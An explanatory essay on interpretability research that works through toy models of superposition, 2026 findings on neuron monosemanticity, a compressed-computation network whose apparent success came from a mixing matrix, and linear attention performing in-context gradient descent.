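| A ReLU follows the readout | Real networks have one where they compute with features |
| Errors are squared | None |

The task is another assumption. This network has to copy every feature to its output, whereas a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its training doesn't reward preserving features that don't help with this prediction.

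In the first experiment, the network had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version without the ReLU learned the five most important features and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

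### Working out the result on paper

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other.

The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces the first one perfectly. For the second it can only give a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average value, p/2. The loss is the variance of the dropped feature. Its square averages p/3, so the variance is

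p/3 − p²/4

The alternative is to store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so that the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, the first output is correct. The second output would be negative, but the ReLU turns it into zero, which is also correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. With two outputs, and a probability of p² that both features are active, the loss is

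p²/3

| Probability that a feature is active | Keep one feature | Store both, with ReLU | Best way to store both, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Storing both features gives a lower loss than dropping one whenever p is below 4/7. Adjusting the weights and the bias could only improve the packed solution, whereas the solution that drops a feature is already the best of its kind. Dropping a feature adds loss each time that feature appears, but packing adds loss only when the two features appear together, so packing is bound to give the lower loss if a researcher makes the features rare enough.

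The same method works when the features differ in importance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, with I no greater than 1, packing beats dropping the second feature when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). When the second feature is one-tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues made a similar calculation and compared it with trained networks. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The networks switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, packing it and giving it the whole dimension, much as the algebra predicts.

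The algebra shows that packed weights have a lower loss, but not that training will find them. The experiments tested whether it would, and with two hidden dimensions, training often settled on poor arrangements. The researchers therefore fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. This is a reasonable way to find the best arrangement, but it is weaker evidence of what a single training run would produce, and large language models are not picked as the best of hundreds of runs.

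The last column of the table shows what happens without the ReLU. The best packed solution outputs (x₁ − x₂)/2 for the first feature and (x₂ − x₁)/2 for the second, each plus a constant. The error on each output has half the variance of one feature, so the total loss is the same as from dropping a feature. The two losses stay equal as the features become rarer. If one feature is even slightly more important, the best linear solution is to keep that one and drop the other.

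### Sparsity is not enough

An even sparser example makes the role of the ReLU clearer. Suppose there are three features, two hidden dimensions, a linear readout and a squared-error loss. Exactly one feature is active on each input, always with the value 1.

If the network gives two features a dimension each and drops the third, it makes no error on two inputs out of three and an error of 1 on the other. The average loss is 1/3. For the packed solution, place the three features at 120 degrees to one another. When one is active with output c, the other two outputs are −c/2. The loss is

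(1 − c)² + 2(c/2)²

This loss is smallest at c = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 2/9, again 1/3. Letting two features share a single direction also gives a loss of 1/3. With the best possible readout, every encoding that uses both dimensions gives this same loss, because the network keeps a plane out of a three-dimensional space and the squared error is the same whichever plane it keeps.

With the ReLU restored and c set to 1, the active feature gives 1 and the other two give −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The packed loss falls from 1/3 to 0. Adding a negative bias would let any number of features fit around the circle without error, provided that only one is active at a time and always at full strength.

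The ReLU at the output works like a change in the loss. When a feature is absent, the ReLU turns any negative value into zero, the correct output, so features can point away from each other without adding to the loss in those cases. Training for the 1986 past-tense network similarly ignored any output on the correct side of zero.

A ReLU isn't the only way to get this effect. Researchers compared four losses by training linear networks on three to five features in two dimensions. With squared error, the features had no consistent arrangement and often nearly overlapped. Raising the errors to the fourth power kept them apart. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict text, gave the clearest packing, but it can be used in this setting only when one feature is active at a time. Experiments that use squared error with a linear readout may therefore underestimate how readily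 a language model would pack features, at least near its output.

Changing which outputs the loss counts can also remove almost all of the penalty for packing. In another experiment, a network without a ReLU had 100 features and two dimensions. Each input had one target feature with a value of up to 1, and sometimes other features were weakly active, with values of up to 0.1. The loss scored only the target's output. When the researchers then activated the features one by one, 31 of them produced the highest output in their own position. Without the weak background activity, more than 50 did.

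Critics objected that this loss ignores false alarms. A network could report every feature as present on every input without increasing the loss, as long as the target's value was right. For example, if all 100 columns of W have length 1, a feature that is active alone comes out with exactly the right value, even if all the columns point the same way. Only the background activity can push the columns apart during training. One critic had tried similar losses and found that they made the task unrealistically easy. The experimenters replied that real networks may have effective ways of handling interference. That's possible, but then the experiment should include such a mechanism, because scoring only the target assumes that it already works.

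These experiments all use sparse data, but two dimensions hold two features, five, or several dozen, depending on the readout and the loss. When a toy network packs features, that is very weak evidence that a language model does, because the toy network would have packed them whether or not the language model does. Researchers can still use the result to decide what to check in the language model: how rare its features are, how often they occur together, and how much interference harms its performance.

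### Shapes the researchers did not choose

Some of Elhage and colleagues' findings would have been much harder to predict. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, varied how often the features were active, and estimated how many dimensions the network used per feature. As features became rarer, this figure stuck at 1, and then at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. One might have expected it to fall smoothly as the network packed in more features.

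To see why, they calculated each feature's own share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including i itself, points in feature i's direction. The shares clustered at a few fractions, each matching a geometric shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
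|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Training had divided the 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces, with a separate shape in each. Features in different subspaces don't interfere at all.

Part of this follows from the design. When features are very rare, almost all the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. If the features are also equally important, minimising the loss is close to the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere. Anyone who noticed that connection would expect symmetrical shapes. It would have been much harder to predict which shapes would appear, or that one of them would persist over such a wide range.

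Different arrangements of features can have nearly the same loss. Suppose five features share two dimensions and one is active at full strength. In a pentagon, the active feature's two neighbours each receive interference of about 0.31, and the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two, so the loss is about 0.19. If the network instead stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth, the average loss is 0.20. Adjusting the bias and the lengths of the feature vectors lowers the pentagon's loss further. But when Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

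The symmetry also depends on identical features, which real data is unlikely to have. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and was probably due at least in part to their toy model. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The experiments with correlated features in "Toy Models of Superposition" received less attention but bear more directly on the later dispute. Features came in pairs that were either both present or both absent. When features were rare, the network gave each one its own direction and placed the members of each pair side by side. When features were common, it merged each pair into a single direction that represented their sum. Merging is a different way to save space, since it replaces two specific features with a more general one. It isn't available in the basic model, where the features are independent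 and so have no shared structure for a general feature to capture.

### Matching the toy model to a language model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used the same network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to explain patterns in a real one. If two layers hold packed features, the calculated connections between their features include accidental ones, which they call interference weights. Anthropic researchers had seen signs of these in a small one-layer language model. Most connections from a feature to the model's output were small and seemed meaningless. When two models were trained from different random starting points, their large connections matched but their small ones did not.

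A toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions showed both patterns. Olah and colleagues stopped its training early because it matched the language model better that way. Its real and accidental connections still differed too clearly in size, whereas those in the language model overlapped. The researchers therefore built a more complicated version and listed four things it should reproduce. They found settings that reproduced three, but the match did not last when they trained the network to the end.

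This shows that superposition could produce the patterns, but it is weaker evidence that it did, because the researchers searched for settings that matched and chose when to stop training. Ordinary noise would also produce small connections that differ between two training runs. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all of them.

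### What language models show

By late 2026, researchers had much better evidence about real networks. Most of it concerns neurons, and the basic toy model doesn't have neurons in the relevant sense. Its hidden layer is linear, so no single hidden unit is special, and rotating all the hidden directions together doesn't change the network's output.

A modern language model contains both kinds of structure. Every layer reads from and adds to its residual stream, which has no special directions either. Within the layers, MLP blocks pass information through hidden units with a nonlinear function, and these units are the neurons that people try to interpret. Elhage and colleagues compared their basic model to the residual stream and built a separate version for neurons, with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Some of its neurons represented one feature and others represented several. But Elhage and colleagues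 acknowledged that the hidden ReLU did nothing useful in this task, and that training avoided its effect whenever possible, for example by making all the biases positive. Their published pictures showed the best of 1,000 runs for each setting.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of packed neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had earlier found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata later found that no later neuron read that combination. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars also had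 a simpler explanation, that it responded to a V shape found in both.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, but with the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new one. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have remained. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not mix unrelated things. The basic toy model could not have produced this result, which resembles the merging in the 2022 experiments with correlated features.

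Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used automated methods and found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model.

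The 90 per cent figure depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. It also depends on counting each pole separately. The toy model's most common way of packing features is to store two unrelated ones in opposite directions, and a neuron that did this would count as two clean poles. A high share of clean poles therefore rules out the more tangled kinds of packing, but not this one. It would help to know how often a neuron's two poles have unrelated jobs.

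In work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) measured what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of judging neurons by what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

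This is better evidence against tangled neurons than a list of the inputs that activate them, since the same output can be useful in several contexts. It probably doesn't settle the question of opposite pairs either, because a neuron is never positive and negative at the same time.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons were 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages in which a neuron was active from random text. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language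 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders.

The sparsity result looks less striking across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text if their loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two other models, both mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model routes text to experts. These findings mean that a large model would not be easy to understand even if its neurons were readable. They do not show that neurons mix unrelated features, since a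 model can need many neurons that are each clean.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that some researchers were more sceptical of the whole argument. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's point about how much remains unexplained would hold with or without superposition.

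In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who has also worked on toy models, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She thinks the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Packing features everywhere, she argues, would create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also notes that one method for splitting a model's weights into working parts yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. A different toy model addresses the separate question of whether a network can compute more functions than it has neurons, rather than just store more features.

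The evidence on neurons therefore doesn't refute the 2022 model, which in its basic form wasn't about neurons. It does count against the common inference from that model that neurons mix unrelated things because the network has run out of room. The success of sparse autoencoders isn't strong evidence for that inference either, because the usual summary scores often don't distinguish what a network has learned from patterns that also appear in networks with random weights.

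## Compressed computation, a wiring detail and a change of loss

Storing many features in few dimensions helps a network only if it can also compute with them. Researchers ask whether a layer can perform computation in superposition, meaning that it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. In 2025 a small network appeared to do this. A second group traced its success to a detail of its wiring, and a year later training with a different loss produced a network that probably computes this way. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, is an author of all three papers.

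### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the network to test a method they had invented for taking networks apart. The method splits the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. To check such a method, researchers need networks whose inner workings they already know.

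The network has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise takes a value between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons and adds them to the neurons' output. This supplies the xᵢ terms, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

An obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the rest. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, and ignoring it then causes no error. The other half of the time the error is x itself, whose square averages 1/3. The loss on an ignored function is therefore

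½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

The other 50 functions have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. (These figures are divided by the probability that an input is active, so they don't depend on how rare the inputs are.)

The trained network reached about 0.06. When one input was 1 and the rest were zero, the matching output was about 1.6 for every input. The correct answer is 2, and a network that computed only half the functions would give 2 for some inputs and 1 for the others. The 50 neurons seemed to be computing all 100 functions, though imprecisely.

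Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they gave what they had found a separate name, compressed computation.

### How the mixing matrix arises

The network gives each input a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space before passing it to the neurons, and at the end it reads each output along the same direction as the corresponding input. These directions are only nearly perpendicular, so each output also picks up a little of every other active input.

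Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first posted online in June 2025, worked out what this does to the task. Let W be a table whose 100 columns are the random directions, each of length 1. Then

output = WᵀWx + contribution of the neurons

The diagonal entries of WᵀW are all 1, so each input reaches its own output unchanged. The other entries are the overlaps between pairs of directions, and their typical size is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Since the whole network should output x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply the difference:

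target for the neurons = x + ReLU(x) − WᵀWx = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and M is the mixing matrix. Suppose the directions of inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03, and only input 2 is active, with value 1. The connection then adds 0.03 to output 1, where the correct answer is 0, so the neurons should add −0.03 there.

Braun and colleagues had written the same sum and called its first term a "noisy identity". They thought the connection might help training but did not think it was the source of the low loss.

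Surprisingly, this extra demand makes the task easier, because the neurons can use the mixing to lower the loss. If they computed half the functions and ignored the mixing, the loss would rise from 0.083 to about 0.117. A rough calculation shows how they can do better. Suppose only one input is active at a time and the neurons respond only to positive inputs. For positive inputs, they then have to reproduce the table I + M, and 50 neurons can cover only 50 of its 100 independent directions. Without mixing, all directions count equally, and leaving out any 50 gives the earlier loss of 0.0833. Mixing stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the neurons can cover the stretched ones and leave out those that matter least.

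There is also a cost, because the mixing goes uncorrected whenever the active input is negative. If M is symmetric and random, with entries of standard deviation σ, a standard result about random matrices gives

loss ≈ 0.083 − 1.4σ + 25σ²

| Size of the mixing, σ | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 0.065 |
| 0.03 | 0.063 |
| 0.04 | 0.067 |
| 0.06 | 0.088 |

### Removing the mixing

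Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with random mixing matrices of different sizes and found much the same curve, with the loss falling as σ increased to about 0.03 and then rising. A symmetric random matrix reproduced the original network's results almost exactly. Without mixing, the networks' loss on sparse inputs did not fall below 0.0833.

It was still possible that mixing only helps training find a good solution, which would then work without mixing. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean data. The loss immediately returned to the baseline.

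The weights also fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that the mixing matrix stretches most. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from the mixing matrix alone, without training, and these beat the baseline for a range of σ. They did not match the trained network's loss, so part of its solution remained unexplained.

Bhagat and colleagues also explained why sparsity had seemed to matter little. When inputs are active more than about 20 per cent of the time, training produces a different solution, which gives half the functions a neuron each and approximates the rest with a constant. This also beats the baseline, but only on dense inputs. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so they saw good results at every sparsity and could not tell there were two solutions.

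The connection would therefore have brought the loss below 0.0833 whether or not 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLU functions. The choice of 1,000 dimensions also mattered, because σ is one over the square root of the number of dimensions. At 1,000, σ is 0.032, close to the best value. With 100, σ would be 0.1 and the estimated loss about 0.19, far worse than the baseline. With millions, there would be almost no mixing to exploit.

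The 2025 version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* called this a coincidence. But Braun and colleagues wrote that they chose a width of 1,000 because the trained network beat the baseline there. A width chosen that way is likely to give a helpful amount of mixing.

### Grading tools without an answer key

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) had meanwhile used the network to test a second method. Their paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, included the network among toy models with "known ground-truth mechanisms". Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 components, one for each input. The older method also split the output weights into about 100 separate components, but the newer one split them into 50 that always acted together and so amounted to a single component.

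Bushnaq and colleagues thought the newer answer was right and blamed a badly chosen setting in the older method. They may well be correct, but they also said they had been unsure which answer to expect, and a testbed can't settle a disagreement between two tools if nobody knows what it contains.

### Fourth powers instead of squares

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. The paper then trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the errors. The idea came from Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original network's designers, who had commented on the 2025 post that a loss that "punishes outlier errors more" might be needed.

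An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, but a hundred times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Ignoring a function causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones, so the new loss strongly favours sharing.

How strongly can be estimated on paper. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1, and the network outputs c for it. The other 99 outputs should be zero but receive some interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a version of a known bound on this interference. With twice as many features as neurons, the squares of the 99 errors add up to at least c² on average. If the interference is spread evenly, each error is c/√99, and the loss with exponent q is

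(1 − c)^q + 99 × (c/√99)^q

| Exponent q | Best output c | Loss with shared neurons | Loss when ignoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

At exponent 2, the two solutions have the same loss, just as the packed and unpacked arrangements of three features did in the earlier example. Above 2, sharing gives a much lower loss.

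The trained networks followed this pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each time the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the errors across functions by the mean error. If half the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors, this ratio is 1. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher exponents.

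With the fourth power, the network's output for an active feature was about 0.81 times the correct value, close to the 0.82 in the table. The network's loss was 28 times lower than the loss from ignoring half the functions. The table suggests a larger advantage, but it assumes perfectly even interference and a single active feature, whereas the experiment had two active features on average.

### A code for each feature

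The calculation doesn't show how the network shares its neurons, or whether training will produce a good way to do it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the weights from inputs to neurons fell into two distinct groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. Each feature had large weights to only five, six or seven neurons, which serve as its code. Each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. There are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so 100 features can easily have codes that overlap very little.

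When a feature is active and positive, the neurons in its code switch on. The small negative weights push the other neurons below zero, so the ReLU sets their output to zero. The output weights then decode which feature was active. They are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Replacing the trained output weights with an exact scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15 per cent.

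They also tested the codes directly by moving the activity that one feature produced in its neurons to the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The strongest output was always the second feature, so the choice of neurons, rather than the exact strength of their activity, identifies the feature.

Once the codes are known, three numbers describe most of the network: the large weight, the small weight and the output scale. A network rebuilt from the codes and these numbers had a loss 13 per cent higher than the original. Codes designed by hand did about as well if they overlapped little and used every neuron equally often. Random codes, with no attempt to reduce overlap, gave a loss within a factor of two of the trained network's. The particular codes that training found therefore matter much less than whether features have codes at all.

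### Building a testbed and testing a hypothesis

Changing the loss until the wanted behaviour appears is a fair way to build a testbed, because researchers grading a tool need to know what the network contains but not how it got there. They could also set the weights by hand, but Braun and colleagues had found their method especially hard to run on a hand-coded network and suspected this was because it hadn't been trained. A trained network with a known mechanism avoids that problem.

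Such networks are also more useful now that researchers at Goodfire have extended this family of methods to full language models, for which there is no known correct answer to check against. The correct answer for the repaired network is not quite complete either, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand the variation in its large weights. If a tool reported extra structure in those weights, they could not yet say whether it was wrong.

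The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training leads to computation in superposition. The researchers adopted the new loss after squared error had failed, and the table above predicts sharing for every exponent they then tried. Someone who doubts that language models compute this way could accept the table and expect the same result. Beyond what the table predicts, the experiment shows that training can find a shared solution from random starting weights.

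Squared error was an arbitrary choice too, which weakens the earlier negative result. If squared error gives no reason to prefer sharing, a network that fails to share under it is poor evidence about networks trained with other losses. Squared error also looks like the special case, since even an exponent of 2.5 changed the outcome. But language models are trained with neither squared error nor a fourth-power loss, and their training doesn't score the individual features inside a layer. An error in one of those features matters only through its effect on later layers and the final prediction, and nobody knows whether that effect grows more like the square of the error or its fourth power.

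Other experiments confirm that the loss matters a great deal, and that even with the better loss, training improves only modestly on random codes. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and calculated how many features could be active at once before a simple linear rule might fail to detect one of them. With 200 neurons, the limit was about eight for networks trained on the fourth power of the error, one for those trained on squared error, and about six for untrained random codes.

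The form of the solution also depends on the task. The five-to-seven-neuron codes resemble a theoretical design in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) for a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. But when Newgas (2025) trained networks on that task in *Compressed Computation*, the networks learned a different solution, in which every neuron contributed to every output. Newgas had also adjusted the loss to give the rare cases with active inputs as much total weight as the common case where both are off. The appearance of small codes in one toy network is therefore not enough reason to expect them in a language model.

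A real test of the hypothesis would keep both the loss that language models use and their residual connection, which the repaired network lacks. In a comment, Bushnaq suggested instead using a task with several steps, where later steps need many rough intermediate results. Sharing neurons might then be useful without a special loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether their result would hold in networks with several layers.

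## In-context learning in an architecture that matches gradient descent

The compressed-computation network had a low loss because of a wiring detail whose effect its designers had not recognised. One group studying in-context learning chose its network's wiring deliberately. The group wanted to know whether language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent, and tested this in a small network that could do little other than gradient descent.

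### Learning from a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review correctly.

Training does change the weights, usually by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way. A number called the learning rate sets the length of the step.

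In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is gradient descent, which the network carries out on its internal activity as it reads the prompt. That would make the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that runs its own optimisation process. Some safety researchers wanted to study a real example because such a model might optimise for something other than its training goal.

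The experiments used linear regression. Each prompt had ten examples, and each example paired an input x, a list of ten numbers, with an answer y. The answer was the dot product of x with ten hidden weights (the sum of the products of matching entries). The weights were new in every prompt. The network then received another input, x_q, and had to predict its answer.

Von Oswald and colleagues also simplified the network. Modern language models are transformers, which receive text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and pass information between them through attention layers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the other tokens' keys, and uses these scores to weight their values. Standard attention first puts the scores through a softmax, so the weights are positive and add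 up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which gives linear attention, and called this their "first (and only) departure" from the standard model. But they also departed from it by joining each input and its answer in a single token, and by leaving the MLP blocks out of their first networks.

### One sum with two descriptions

Suppose a learner tries to find the hidden weights by gradient descent. Call its estimate u. Its loss over N examples is

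L(u) = (1/2N) Σ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient is (1/N) Σ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If the estimate starts at zero, one step with learning rate η gives

u₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

u₁·x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

Linear attention multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ, the query is x_q and the output weight is η/N, this is the same sum.

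The table shows three cases with hidden weights 2 and −1, two examples, and a learning rate of 2, so η/N is 1. In the first row, the sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1.

| Examples in the prompt | New input | Correct answer | One gradient step, or linear attention | Same layer with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
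| (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1.27 |

In the third row the two inputs overlap, and one gradient step gets the sign wrong. Linear attention makes the same mistake. Softmax attention does not match gradient descent, because its output is always an average of the answers in the prompt. In the second row, the new input and the correct answer both change sign, but the average stays at 0.5.

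### How little else the layer could do

The algebra shows that, with suitable weights, a single layer of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) later proved that no other weights give the layer a lower loss when the prompts' inputs and hidden weights come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

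An informal argument shows why. With joined tokens, the layer can use the examples only through sums of products of two entries from the same token. Each product multiplies two input entries, the answer by itself, or an input entry by the answer. If every hidden weight changes sign, all the answers do too, and so should the prediction. The first two kinds of sum don't change, so they can't help predict the sign and on average only add error. That leaves the third kind, Σ yᵢxᵢ. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, the best layer treats all directions alike, so the result is a gradient step with only the learning rate left to find.

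The best layer is also bad at the task. With ten examples in ten dimensions, as in the 2022 experiments, one gradient step can at best reduce the squared error to about half the variance of the answers. Ordinary algebra would solve the ten equations exactly, but the layer uses one gradient step because it can't do anything better.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer performs a preconditioned gradient step, which rescales the directions to compensate. Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rule that generates the answers with nonlinear ones, such as a random neural network. The best layer still performed one step of gradient descent for linear regression, which they attribute to "the constraint imposed by the architecture". This is the clearest sign that the result is built in, because the same algorithm appears even when a different one would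 suit the task better.

The symmetry of the data also matters. According to *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024), if the hidden weights have a nonzero mean, a linear attention layer has an error it cannot remove, and adding an MLP reduces that error.

### What training found

None of this guarantees that training reaches the best weights, which was an open question in 2022. Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained layers with a layer whose weights they had set by hand. The trained and hand-set layers had the same loss and responded almost identically to changes in the new input. After a simple rescaling, their weights matched. Both got worse to the same extent on inputs larger than those used in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett later proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2024) that training with very small steps does reach the best weights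 in a similar setting.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, credited the 2022 paper with checking what training finds but called the match "almost a given". It argued that a gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, and that a linear attention layer can represent any linear operation. That goes a little too far, because the layer multiplies the new input by numbers that depend on the examples. But the symmetry argument leads to much the same conclusion.

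Deeper networks were a better test because they had more options. Networks with two or five linear attention layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, and their predictions did not match it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they called GD++ fitted well. Before each step, it shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that the steps make more even progress. GD++ has one adjustable number besides the learning rate, and for the five-layer network they tuned both separately for each layer, which made ten numbers in all. According to the forum post, this gave them free parameters to adjust until the results fitted. That objection is reasonable, although the fit also held on inputs unlike those used in training.

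The researchers also presented each input and its answer as separate tokens, as in ordinary text. A two-layer network then matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, apparently because the first layer had to pair each input with its answer. The network learned to do this only when its first layer had a softmax. Networks with softmax attention in every layer matched gradient descent less closely.

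Standard transformers are much better at regression than one gradient step. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested a standard transformer on 20-dimensional problems. The table compares the transformer's errors with the lowest error that a single gradient step could reach, calculated for normally distributed inputs. Errors are given as fractions of the variance of the answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Best single gradient step | Trained transformer | Least squares |
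|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.0006 | 0 |

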